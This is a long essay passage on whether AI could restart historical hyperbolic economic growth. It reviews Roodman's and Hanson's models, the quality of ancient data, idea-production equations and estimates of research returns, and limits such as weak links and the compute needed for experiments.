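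Hanson's evidence is weak, as he said himself. He estimates the size of the next jump from only two transitions between three growth modes, and he admits that the data on the earlier transition are poor. On a hyperbola, growth should be rising well before the explosion, but in Hanson's model it can stay at 3% or 4% until a few years before the jump. Today's ordinary growth rates are therefore little evidence against his prediction, which also makes it very hard to test in advance.

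### Roodman's random histories

The most careful attempt to fit the whole record with one process is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), by David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy. Roodman used gross world product (GWP) instead of population. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

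Earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated any deviation from it as error. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes its growth rate and everything that follows. In this model, real history is one of many paths that the same process could have produced. In one of the simulated histories the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

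In Roodman's preferred version, $b$ was 0.55 and the chance of never exploding, starting from 2019, was about 1 in $10^{69}$, although he had hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible. The median explosion year was 2047, give or take 16 years, and other reasonable choices of data moved it to between 2041 and 2060. The 16-year margin assumes that the model is right. The technical paper, which Roodman posted to a public archive in May 2026, contained the same estimate, and its data still ended in 2019.

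Roodman also tested whether his model could have predicted the data it was fitted to. He fitted it only to the record up to 1700, simulated thousands of paths forward, and compared them with what happened. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then repeated the test one data point at a time. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while every data point since 1990 was low. If one process had governed the whole period, the highs and lows should be mixed at random. Instead, the industrial revolution was too sudden for the model, and growth since then has been too slow and steady.

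The model does even worse with living standards. When Roodman fitted it to GWP per person, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE. When he fitted it to population alone, the median explosion date moved to 2175. The 2047 date therefore depends on combining population, which stopped accelerating around 1970, with income per person, which hardly changed until a few centuries ago.

Roodman's best argument is theoretical. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, equipment and education is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. Reinvesting the larger output in the same proportions triples every input in the next round, which multiplies output by nine. The round after that multiplies it by 49. Standard growth models avoid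 this result by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. Roodman found that without such an assumption, steady growth almost never occurs.

Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, answered that steady growth can be explained. If ideas get harder to find, an exponentially growing population produces roughly exponential progress, which would explain why growth in the leading countries hasn't risen since 1880. Roodman objects to this kind of explanation because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without slowing income growth. But the number of researchers kept rising quickly because a growing share of people went into research. Davidson's explanation seems better, though it works only while that share can rise.

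Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model is being pushed beyond the conditions where it works, and as evidence that the world economy is less stable than economists usually assume. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the same explosive tendency led to a collapse.

### Checking the curve against actual growth

The straight line that Roodman draws through his data has a $b$ of about 0.56 and ends in 2047. According to the formula, growth in 2026 should then be

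$$\frac{1}{0.56 \times (2047 - 2026)} \approx 8.5\%$$

Actual world growth is about 3% a year. The gap between it and the curve should be widening fast, because the curve reaches 15% in 2035 and 30% in 2041.

From 2000 to 2019 output grew by about 3.7% a year, while growth on Roodman's curve rose from 3.8% to 6.4%. The curve's figure for 2019, about $79 trillion, is still only 8% above the real one, so the fit looks excellent on his chart. The same illusion kept the doomsday formula looking good until 1993. By 2026 the curve reaches $133 trillion, while actual output is about $90 trillion if it has grown by 3% a year since 2019.

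Doubling times show the mismatch more clearly than totals do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks growth will probably accelerate again, lists them in *Hyperbolic growth*. The table compares his list with Roodman's line. The last row uses Roodman's data.

| Doubling of world output that ended in | Actual length | Length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 years | 500 years |
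| 1570 | 600 | 230 |
| 1765 | 200 | 130 |
| 1860 | 100 | 90 |
| 1900 | 40 | 70 |
| 1940 | 40 | 50 |
| 1960 | 20 | 40 |
| 1975 | 15 | 34 |
| 1995 | 20 | 25 |
| 2019 | 19 | 13 |

The economy grew more slowly than the curve until the middle of the nineteenth century, faster for the next hundred years or more, and more slowly again recently. A random process could produce this pattern, but so would a single large jump in the growth rate that is now complete.

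Researchers disagree on when the trend ended. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) dates the break to 1960. Nielsen, in *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018), dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to about 1950 for output and about 1963 for population, while *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) extends the trend in output to 1973. By any of these dates, the world economy left the trend at least half a century ago.

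### How good are the ancient numbers?

All of these curves depend on figures for periods when hardly anyone was counting. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE back to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Many of the figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A common estimate of the uncertainty is 75% in either direction for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

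Using several data sets helps less than expected because their compilers borrowed from one another. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose output figures Roodman uses, relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Errors can also persist for a long time. Hanson preferred a 1984 calculation that put the number of early humans at half a million. When Roodman multiplied the area and population density in that calculation, he got 9.65 million.

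Some of the numbers also contain assumptions about growth. Maddison has very few estimates of income before 1500, so Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. Historians believe incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer workers shared the same land, but in Roodman's series, world income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

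To check how much such errors might matter, Roodman shrank or inflated all the figures by their margins of error. The median explosion year moved by only three or four years, so the overall shape survives if the errors all run in the same direction. But the test doesn't establish whether growth rose gradually between the invention of farming and the industrial revolution, as it would on a hyperbola, or in a few separate jumps.

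The argument that growth sped up depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the economy's size in the year 1. In an exchange below Garfinkel's post, Christiano reasoned that if the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the preceding 10,000 years. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate would imply about hundredfold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible without any acceleration. Christiano accepted that the estimate could easily be that wrong.

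Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700. His estimate of $b$ ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. He concluded that a one-off transition around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as long-standing hyperbolic growth. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, had little education and did almost no organised research, so their economies could plausibly have followed different rules from ours.

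Christiano objected that a series of jumps has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also argued that if many separate changes caused the industrial revolution, they should have arrived at different times and produced a gradual acceleration. Garfinkel replied that these changes probably reinforced one another, and that historians mostly agree they came within a few centuries. Both accept that the data before 1500 can't settle the matter. In his Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the hyperbola a reasonable but ambiguous fit, although he uses the long acceleration to argue that a transformation is coming.

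Garfinkel's critique weakens the case for any particular date much more than the case for another acceleration. Growth could return to a single long-run curve if it once followed one, or it could jump again if it rose in jumps, as Hanson expects. World growth was once close to zero and later reached several per cent a year, so it would be a mistake to assume that 3% is permanent. But neither account gives a good reason to expect the next change by 2060 in particular.

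### Could AI restart the feedback?

In Kremer's theory, more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The middle step failed when people began to spend higher incomes on comfort and schooling instead of larger families. AI could replace that step, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers on them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggests that growth could speed up again if machine intelligence replaces human labour, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to an explosion.

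This answers the objection about falling birth rates, but the argument now depends on a prediction that a new cause will do what population growth used to do, rather than on a historical trend. The evidence for that prediction has to come from AI, since ancient population figures don't measure how well machines do research.

The old date no longer holds either. Suppose the feedback restarts in 2035 with the economy growing at 3% a year and $b$ still at 0.56. The formula then reaches infinity about 60 years later, in the mid-2090s. Growth would be only about 5% a year in 2060 and would not reach an explosive 30% until the late 2080s. An explosion before 2060 would require considerably stronger feedback than the formula that fits the past 12,000 years implies. AI could make the feedback that strong, because a company can copy a trained system in minutes, while a child takes about twenty years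 to become a researcher.

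## How could AI make technology advance faster?

Each improvement to a machine may make the next one harder to find. I. J. Good left out this possibility when he argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the photocopier as an example of a weak feedback loop. The Xerox 914, which went on sale in 1959, saved trips to the library for researchers, presumably including those designing the next photocopier at Xerox. Better copiers helped people build better copiers, but the effect was so small that it died out almost at once.

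Whether AI behaves like Good's machine or like the photocopier depends on how much research each improvement adds and how much harder it makes the next improvement. Economists have a standard equation for comparing these two effects.

### The equation for producing ideas

The equation comes from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, and many recent models of AI progress start from it:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

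Here $A$ is the level of technology and $L$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra researchers help. With $\lambda = 0.75$, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only 68%, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $L^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$.

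With human researchers, $L$ grows independently of $A$. Technology's growth rate stays constant only if $L^{\lambda}$ rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$, in which case technology grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as the number of researchers. This ratio is about 0.3 in Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy, so 4% more researchers each year produce productivity growth of about 1.25%. Doubling that pace permanently would require 8% more researchers each year, which would multiply their number more than 2,000 times in a century.

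Now suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and let $A$ be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing. When $A$ doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. So $L$ rises in proportion to $A$, and

$$\text{growth rate} = cA^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research: the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The formula is the hyperbola from earlier, with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$.

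If $\beta = 0.5$ and $r = 1.2$, then $\lambda = 0.6$, and each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by about 7% (a factor of $2^{0.1}$). If $r$ is instead 0.8, then $\lambda = 0.4$, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings of $A$ | Growth rate at $r = 1.2$ | Years taken | Growth rate at $r = 0.8$ | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
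| 5 | 1.4 times the original | 4.4 | 0.7 times the original | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2 times | 7.5 | 0.5 times | 13.9 |
| 20 | 4 times | 11.2 | 0.25 times | 41.8 |

At $r = 1.2$ the formula reaches infinity just before the end of the fifteenth year. But after five doublings the two cases are less than a year and a half apart, so people living through one might struggle to tell which it was. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to draw a similar conclusion, that AI research can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and that AI can also progress rapidly without amplifying itself.

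$r$ determines whether growth accelerates, but the gap between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ determines how quickly. With $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, $r$ is still 1.2, but the growth rate rises by 15% with each doubling instead of 7%.

Even an $r$ below 1 could allow a very large burst of progress, because automation would enlarge the research workforce all at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. If automation multiplied the workforce by 1,000 and $\lambda = 0.4$, progress would immediately become 16 times as fast. At $r = 0.8$, it would then slow by 7% each time the software became twice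 as good, and would return to its old pace only after 40 doublings, when the software would be a trillion times better. Software would probably hit some other limit long before that.

That calculation applies the equation to a workforce far larger than any on which economists have tested it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the equation fails at that scale. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, build and test improvements one after another. In Trammell's model, growth also depends on how fast the tools for dividing research among many workers improve. If they improve as fast as the workforce grows, the threshold for $r$ still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the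 technology itself, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly than the technology, AI might raise the growth rate once without making it rise forever. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve.

### How large is r for AI software?

Most estimates of $r$ for AI software are above 1, but not by enough to be sure that it is. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. It finds that the software has probably improved faster, which implies that $r$ is above 1.

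Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated $r$ separately for three subfields of AI. They approximated research labour by counting the different people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% ranges of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise.

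Chan and colleagues averaged the three sets of estimates, which gave $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, and calculated what would happen if AI did all AI research. Each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, when software would be roughly 360 times more efficient. The formula gives infinite efficiency two months later, so it must stop working by about then.

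The averaged $\lambda$ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, although economists usually assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. With the same $r$ but a more conventional $\lambda$ of 0.75, the tenfold acceleration would take about 30 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the result depends much more on whether $r$ is above 1 and stays there than on $\lambda$.

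Chan and colleagues list errors that could make estimates of $r$ too high or too low. Computing power grew very quickly over the period the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from bigger machines, in which case the true $r$ is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after an AI system's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools, and these would make the true $r$ higher. It's also unclear how many researchers a smarter system should count as. Many mediocre researchers may never do what one brilliant researcher can, and then gains in ability would count for more than the model allows.

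Faster software progress also doesn't necessarily mean faster AI progress. In a separate simulation, Forethought assumed that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from extra computing power. If that's right and computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast just to keep AI progress at its present pace.

The threshold of $r = 1$ applies once AI does all the research, but companies are automating it piece by piece. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider this partial automation. They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. They estimate that AI progress would accelerate without any more people or computers if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9% and rising. In a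 note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the nine economists called this calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### From software to chips and factories

Faster progress in AI software may not spread to other technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own software from the broad abilities that make it useful elsewhere, such as in running a hospital or designing a bridge. The narrow abilities may improve much faster because computers can check that kind of work. For technological progress in general to speed up, AI must either become good at research in many fields or start slower feedback loops in the physical world.

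Researchers usually distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and data, and a company can start using the improved system almost immediately to find more. In the chip loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI and run it faster. In the production loop, AI and robots build chip factories, power stations and more robots, so the amount of computing and machinery grows as well as its quality.

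Chips have a much higher $r$ than software. In the Moore's law figures given earlier, transistors per chip doubled about 20 times while the research workforce doubled just over four times. That gives an $r$ of nearly 5, though it ignores the rising cost of chip factories. Yet chip progress never exploded, because people did the research and faster chips didn't produce more people.

If AI did the research instead of people, each increase in chip speed could make the next one come sooner. Ord retells a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers keep Moore's law going and chip speeds double in two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds four years.

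The calculation assumes that only thinking takes time. But a new generation of chips needs new equipment and often a new factory, which takes years to build. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity only if the time each round of a feedback loop takes (its "generation time") shrinks towards zero. If a round always takes at least two years, growth can still be faster than exponential, but there is no singularity in the strict sense. The chip loop therefore has slow rounds despite its strong returns. The software loop is quicker, but it is uncertain how strong its returns are.

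The loops can also strengthen one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth reach infinity within six years. So a loop too weak to accelerate alone could still contribute to an explosion. But the model is a simplification, and Ord's point about generation times applies to it too, so the result is better evidence that the loops could be strong together than that an explosion would come by a particular date.

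### Three ways to reach explosive growth

If AI could do nearly all human work, economic growth could become explosive even without a runaway cycle of AI improving its own software. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why output might then grow by 30% a year.

One way is through increasing returns, which underlie Roodman's argument that reinvested output makes growth speed up. A shortage of workers normally holds this effect back, but machines that could do every job would end the shortage. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates if $r$ plus the returns to capital exceeds 1, where the returns to capital are the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines rises by 1%. They use an $r$ of 0.32 for the whole economy, so growth accelerates if the returns to capital are above 0.68. This condition is much easier to meet than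 $r$ above 1, because the economy can reinvest in machines as well as in ideas.

The AI workforce could also grow very quickly, even if technology stopped improving. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about $15,000 of computing hardware can do as many calculations per second as a human brain. An American worker produces far more than $15,000 of output in a year. If AI software were as efficient as the brain and could do an average worker's job, each AI worker could soon pay for several more. They calculate that output would grow by 30% a year if the economy invested at least a fifth of its output, and Western countries have often saved that much. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the software could do both physical and office jobs at that price.

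The third reason is that even a single change can produce fast growth if it happens quickly. Suppose full automation would eventually make the economy ten times larger. If that took 40 years, the economy would grow about 6% a year. If it took eight years, growth would be about 33% a year and then fall back. Someone who looked only at the annual figures could mistake this temporary surge for the start of a runaway process.

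Erdil and Besiroglu give widespread automation followed by explosive growth about even odds by the end of this century. They caution against high confidence, partly because regulation or scarce inputs could hold growth back, and partly because economists have tested these growth models only on economies that grew by a few per cent a year. Both reasons seem right, and the second applies to every model in this field. Their forecast runs to 2100, so it implies a lower chance before 2060.

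### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress, at the pace of the past hundred years, in less than ten years. Their argument compares how fast human and AI research effort are growing. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. They combine these trends to estimate that the number of AI systems doing research could grow at least 25-fold a year, about 600 times the human growth rate.

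When AI contributes only a small share of research, even 25-fold growth in its contribution adds little to the total. Once AI does about as much research as all human researchers together, its growth accounts for most of the growth in the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider two scenarios for the decade after that point. In the table, "running AI" means using finished systems rather than training new ones.

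| Growth per year after AI matches human research | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest systems | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

They then use the idea production equation, with $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2.4$, to estimate how much research effort a century of progress in a decade would take. Making progress ten times as fast requires 21.5 times as much effort, rather than ten, because extra researchers duplicate work. Ideas also get harder to find ten times as quickly, so to keep up that pace, effort must grow by 40% a year. That multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 600-fold. In the conservative scenario,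 effort rises by far more than that, and the model gives over 300 years' worth of progress in the decade.

A century of productivity growth at 1.25% a year raises productivity about 3.5-fold. Achieving the same gain in ten years would require productivity growth of about 13% a year. That would be unprecedented, though by itself it would be well short of the 30% annual output growth that economists call explosive.

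The argument depends on AI research effort continuing to grow very fast for ten years, and on thinking being able to substitute for the rest of research. It doesn't depend on technology in general accelerating its own progress, since the whole-economy $r$ in this calculation is only about 0.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse also tested a less favourable version, suggested by Trammell, in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. If ideas never get harder to find, a 10 million-fold increase in effort then gives productivity growth of 19.6% a year, compared with 15% for ten times the usual pace. They concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas do get harder to find. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much the billionth researcher would contribute, and nobody has data on that.

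They expect physical experiments to slow progress, but not enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade, because AI could plan experiments much more carefully, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also argue that progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. This second argument is weaker, because their equation measures the productivity of the whole economy, and a century of progress in mathematics wouldn't raise that much if new drugs and power stations arrived at the old pace.

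### What could still be accelerating after 2035?

The software loop might be over by 2035. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, the doublings get shorter so quickly that any number of them would fit within 19 months. Training runs and experiments would make the loop take longer, but if it began in 2028, it could easily reach its limits before 2035. Even with the much weaker feedback of the earlier example, where $r = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the whole process would take less than six years if the first doubling took 4.5 months.

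More room for improvement would hardly lengthen the acceleration. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, and they think software could eventually become far more efficient than the brain. A 100,000-fold gain is about 17 doublings. If the limit were twice as many doublings away, AI would end up vastly better, but on Chan and colleagues' figures the extra doublings would add only a few days. AI software will therefore be speeding up after 2035 only if full automation of AI research arrives late or each round of improvement is slow.

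Growth in computing power may also stop. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before electricity supply limited them, probably well within a decade. Further growth after 2035 would require better chips or many more power stations, so it would depend on the chip and production loops.

Those two loops are the most likely to cause an acceleration in the 2040s and 2050s, because they start later and each round takes years. The chip loop needs AI that can do most chip research, and physical limits that still allow better chips. The production loop needs robots that can do most manual work cheaply, and owners who reinvest much of what the robots produce. A software explosion that ended in 2032 could help supply the engineers for both loops, so the fastest AI progress might end before the economy grows fastest.

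The century of progress in a decade would come mostly after 2035 if AI matches human research effort around that date. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely by 2045 and could happen well before 2035. The fast pace would not sustain itself afterwards, because $r$ for the whole economy is below 1. Research effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year to hold progress at ten times its old speed. If research effort stopped growing in 2045, the pace of progress would halve in a little over three years, based on their figures for $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

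## What could keep progress from accelerating?

Even if AI did research thousands of times faster than people, technology might speed up only a little. Research also takes experiments, equipment and money, and a discovery changes the economy only once people build and use something new. Some of these limits could cap how far progress goes, while others would only delay it.

### Weak links

Suppose a research project takes ten months, five of thinking and five of laboratory work. If AI does the thinking instantly and the laboratory work takes as long as before, the project still takes five months. Speeding up half of a process without limit therefore at most doubles the speed of the whole. More generally, if AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast, the whole process becomes

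$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

times as fast.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Whole process if that share is 10 times as fast | Whole process if that share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

A century of progress in a decade would need a tenfold speed-up. If the work left to people goes no faster than it does now, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the total to make that possible. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% would lift the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold, a far larger gain than going from nothing to 90%.

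Economists know a version of this problem as Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s William Baumol observed that playing a string quartet still takes as many musicians and minutes as it always has, while factories keep becoming more productive. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on things like teaching and nursing, where productivity hardly rises. The economy's growth then depends more and more on its slowest parts. Similarly, laboratory work's share of the project rises from half to all of it as the project shrinks from ten months to five.

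In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI, including AI that invents things. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains their result without equations. If machines can do every part of inventing, growth accelerates without limit. If people still have to do parts that are important enough, growth stays steady however good machines become at the rest.

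How important the remaining parts are depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. For two tasks with outputs $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, economists often write total output as

$$Y = \left(Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ this becomes $Y = 1/(1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2)$. If both tasks start with equal output and only $Y_1$ then grows without limit, $Y$ can at most double, as in the research project. Total output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity $\sigma$ is below 1. If $\sigma$ is above 1, unlimited output of one task makes the total unlimited too.

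Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that $\sigma$ is well below 1, and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour. Within any single task, though, their model lets a machine replace a person completely. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. So automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower.

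In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion notably slow, but it would be very fast for anyone asking about the decades after 2035. Growth in that scenario is already 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

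Their historical evidence is also weaker than their theory. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and in which years, a step they call "heroic", and they label the draft preliminary.

Charles Jones often illustrates weak links with software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, so unlimited amounts of it would make us only about 2% richer. That arithmetic is right for what software does today, but a program that could manage a building site would take over work outside that 2%. People who expect explosive growth have this kind of automation in mind. Bayesian Investor thinks it will come earlier than Jones allows, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

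Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Both sides accept that a process is only as fast as its slowest essential step, but they disagree about how long people will be that step. Past machines each did a few tasks, so the remaining tasks were automated slowly, one after another. A system that could learn almost any job might take over many of the last tasks within a few years of each other, and nobody can estimate from historical data how likely that is. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones expects people to keep doing tasks such as deciding which matrix to invert, even though computers can do the inversion very quickly.

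### Diminishing returns

AI research might get harder more quickly than AI gets better at it. That would mean $r$ is below 1, whereas most estimates for AI software put it above 1. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the technology forecaster and novelist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

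Naam uses measurements from inside AI companies instead of assuming that an AI system can stand in for a researcher. OpenAI reported that its models, working without human help, succeeded 86% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The tasks differ, as Naam says, so the comparison is imprecise, but the gap suggests that test scores exaggerate how much research AI can do alone.

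Naam adds in a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. He calls his estimate of five to ten a "tentative calibration". It covers the software loop and assumes the loop stays as strong as measured, so it would change if AI became much better at research or someone made a conceptual breakthrough.

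Cunningham and colleagues found a much smaller gap. In their model the strength of the loop is a product of three numbers, and AI progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

- **The return to research**, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The extra research from each additional point of AI ability**, which they put at about 9%. Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive, over a period when its models gained 16 points, and $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$.
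- **The points gained from better software**, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.

The product is about 0.6, so the loop would need to become stronger, but by less than a factor of two. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had made the engineers only 1.6 times as productive, as in OpenAI's experiments, the product would be about 0.19 and the loop would need to be roughly five times stronger, which is at the lower end of Naam's range. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers, which companies mostly get by asking the researchers.

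Counting experiments may also understate that help. A researcher with a good assistant might choose better experiments instead of running more, and a shortage of computers would limit the number however useful the assistant was. So the true figure is probably between 1.6 and four.

Naam also questions how much adding AI researchers would speed up progress. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam argues that in experiments with teams of AI agents, each doubling of the team adds at most a fixed amount to the difficulty of the problems it can solve, and often less. Suppose doubling the team adds one unit to a research output of ten, while each doubling of software efficiency takes 40% more research than the one before. Output then rises by 10% when it needs to rise by 40% to keep progress steady, so progress slows.

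OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, looks like a counterexample. Naam answers that we know how many agents OpenAI ran, but not what the extra ones contributed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* gives a reason to expect better results in future. Earlier attempts to make agents cooperate worked poorly, but OpenAI has begun training models alongside other agents and giving them tools to message each other. Experiments on models without such training may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

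The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI will improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from failing at sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, he argues, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He also points out that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and can run around the clock, so an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much each week. This is a good argument that the loop will get stronger, but it doesn't establish that 50 times as much work would produce anything like 50 times as much progress, which Naam disputes.

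The loop could also get stronger for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI improves some parts of its own training but not others. If training needs two kinds of computation and AI reduces the amount needed of only one, the other soon makes up nearly all of the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

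### Computers for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, 10% went into the final training of its models and 90% into experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share today's computers, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

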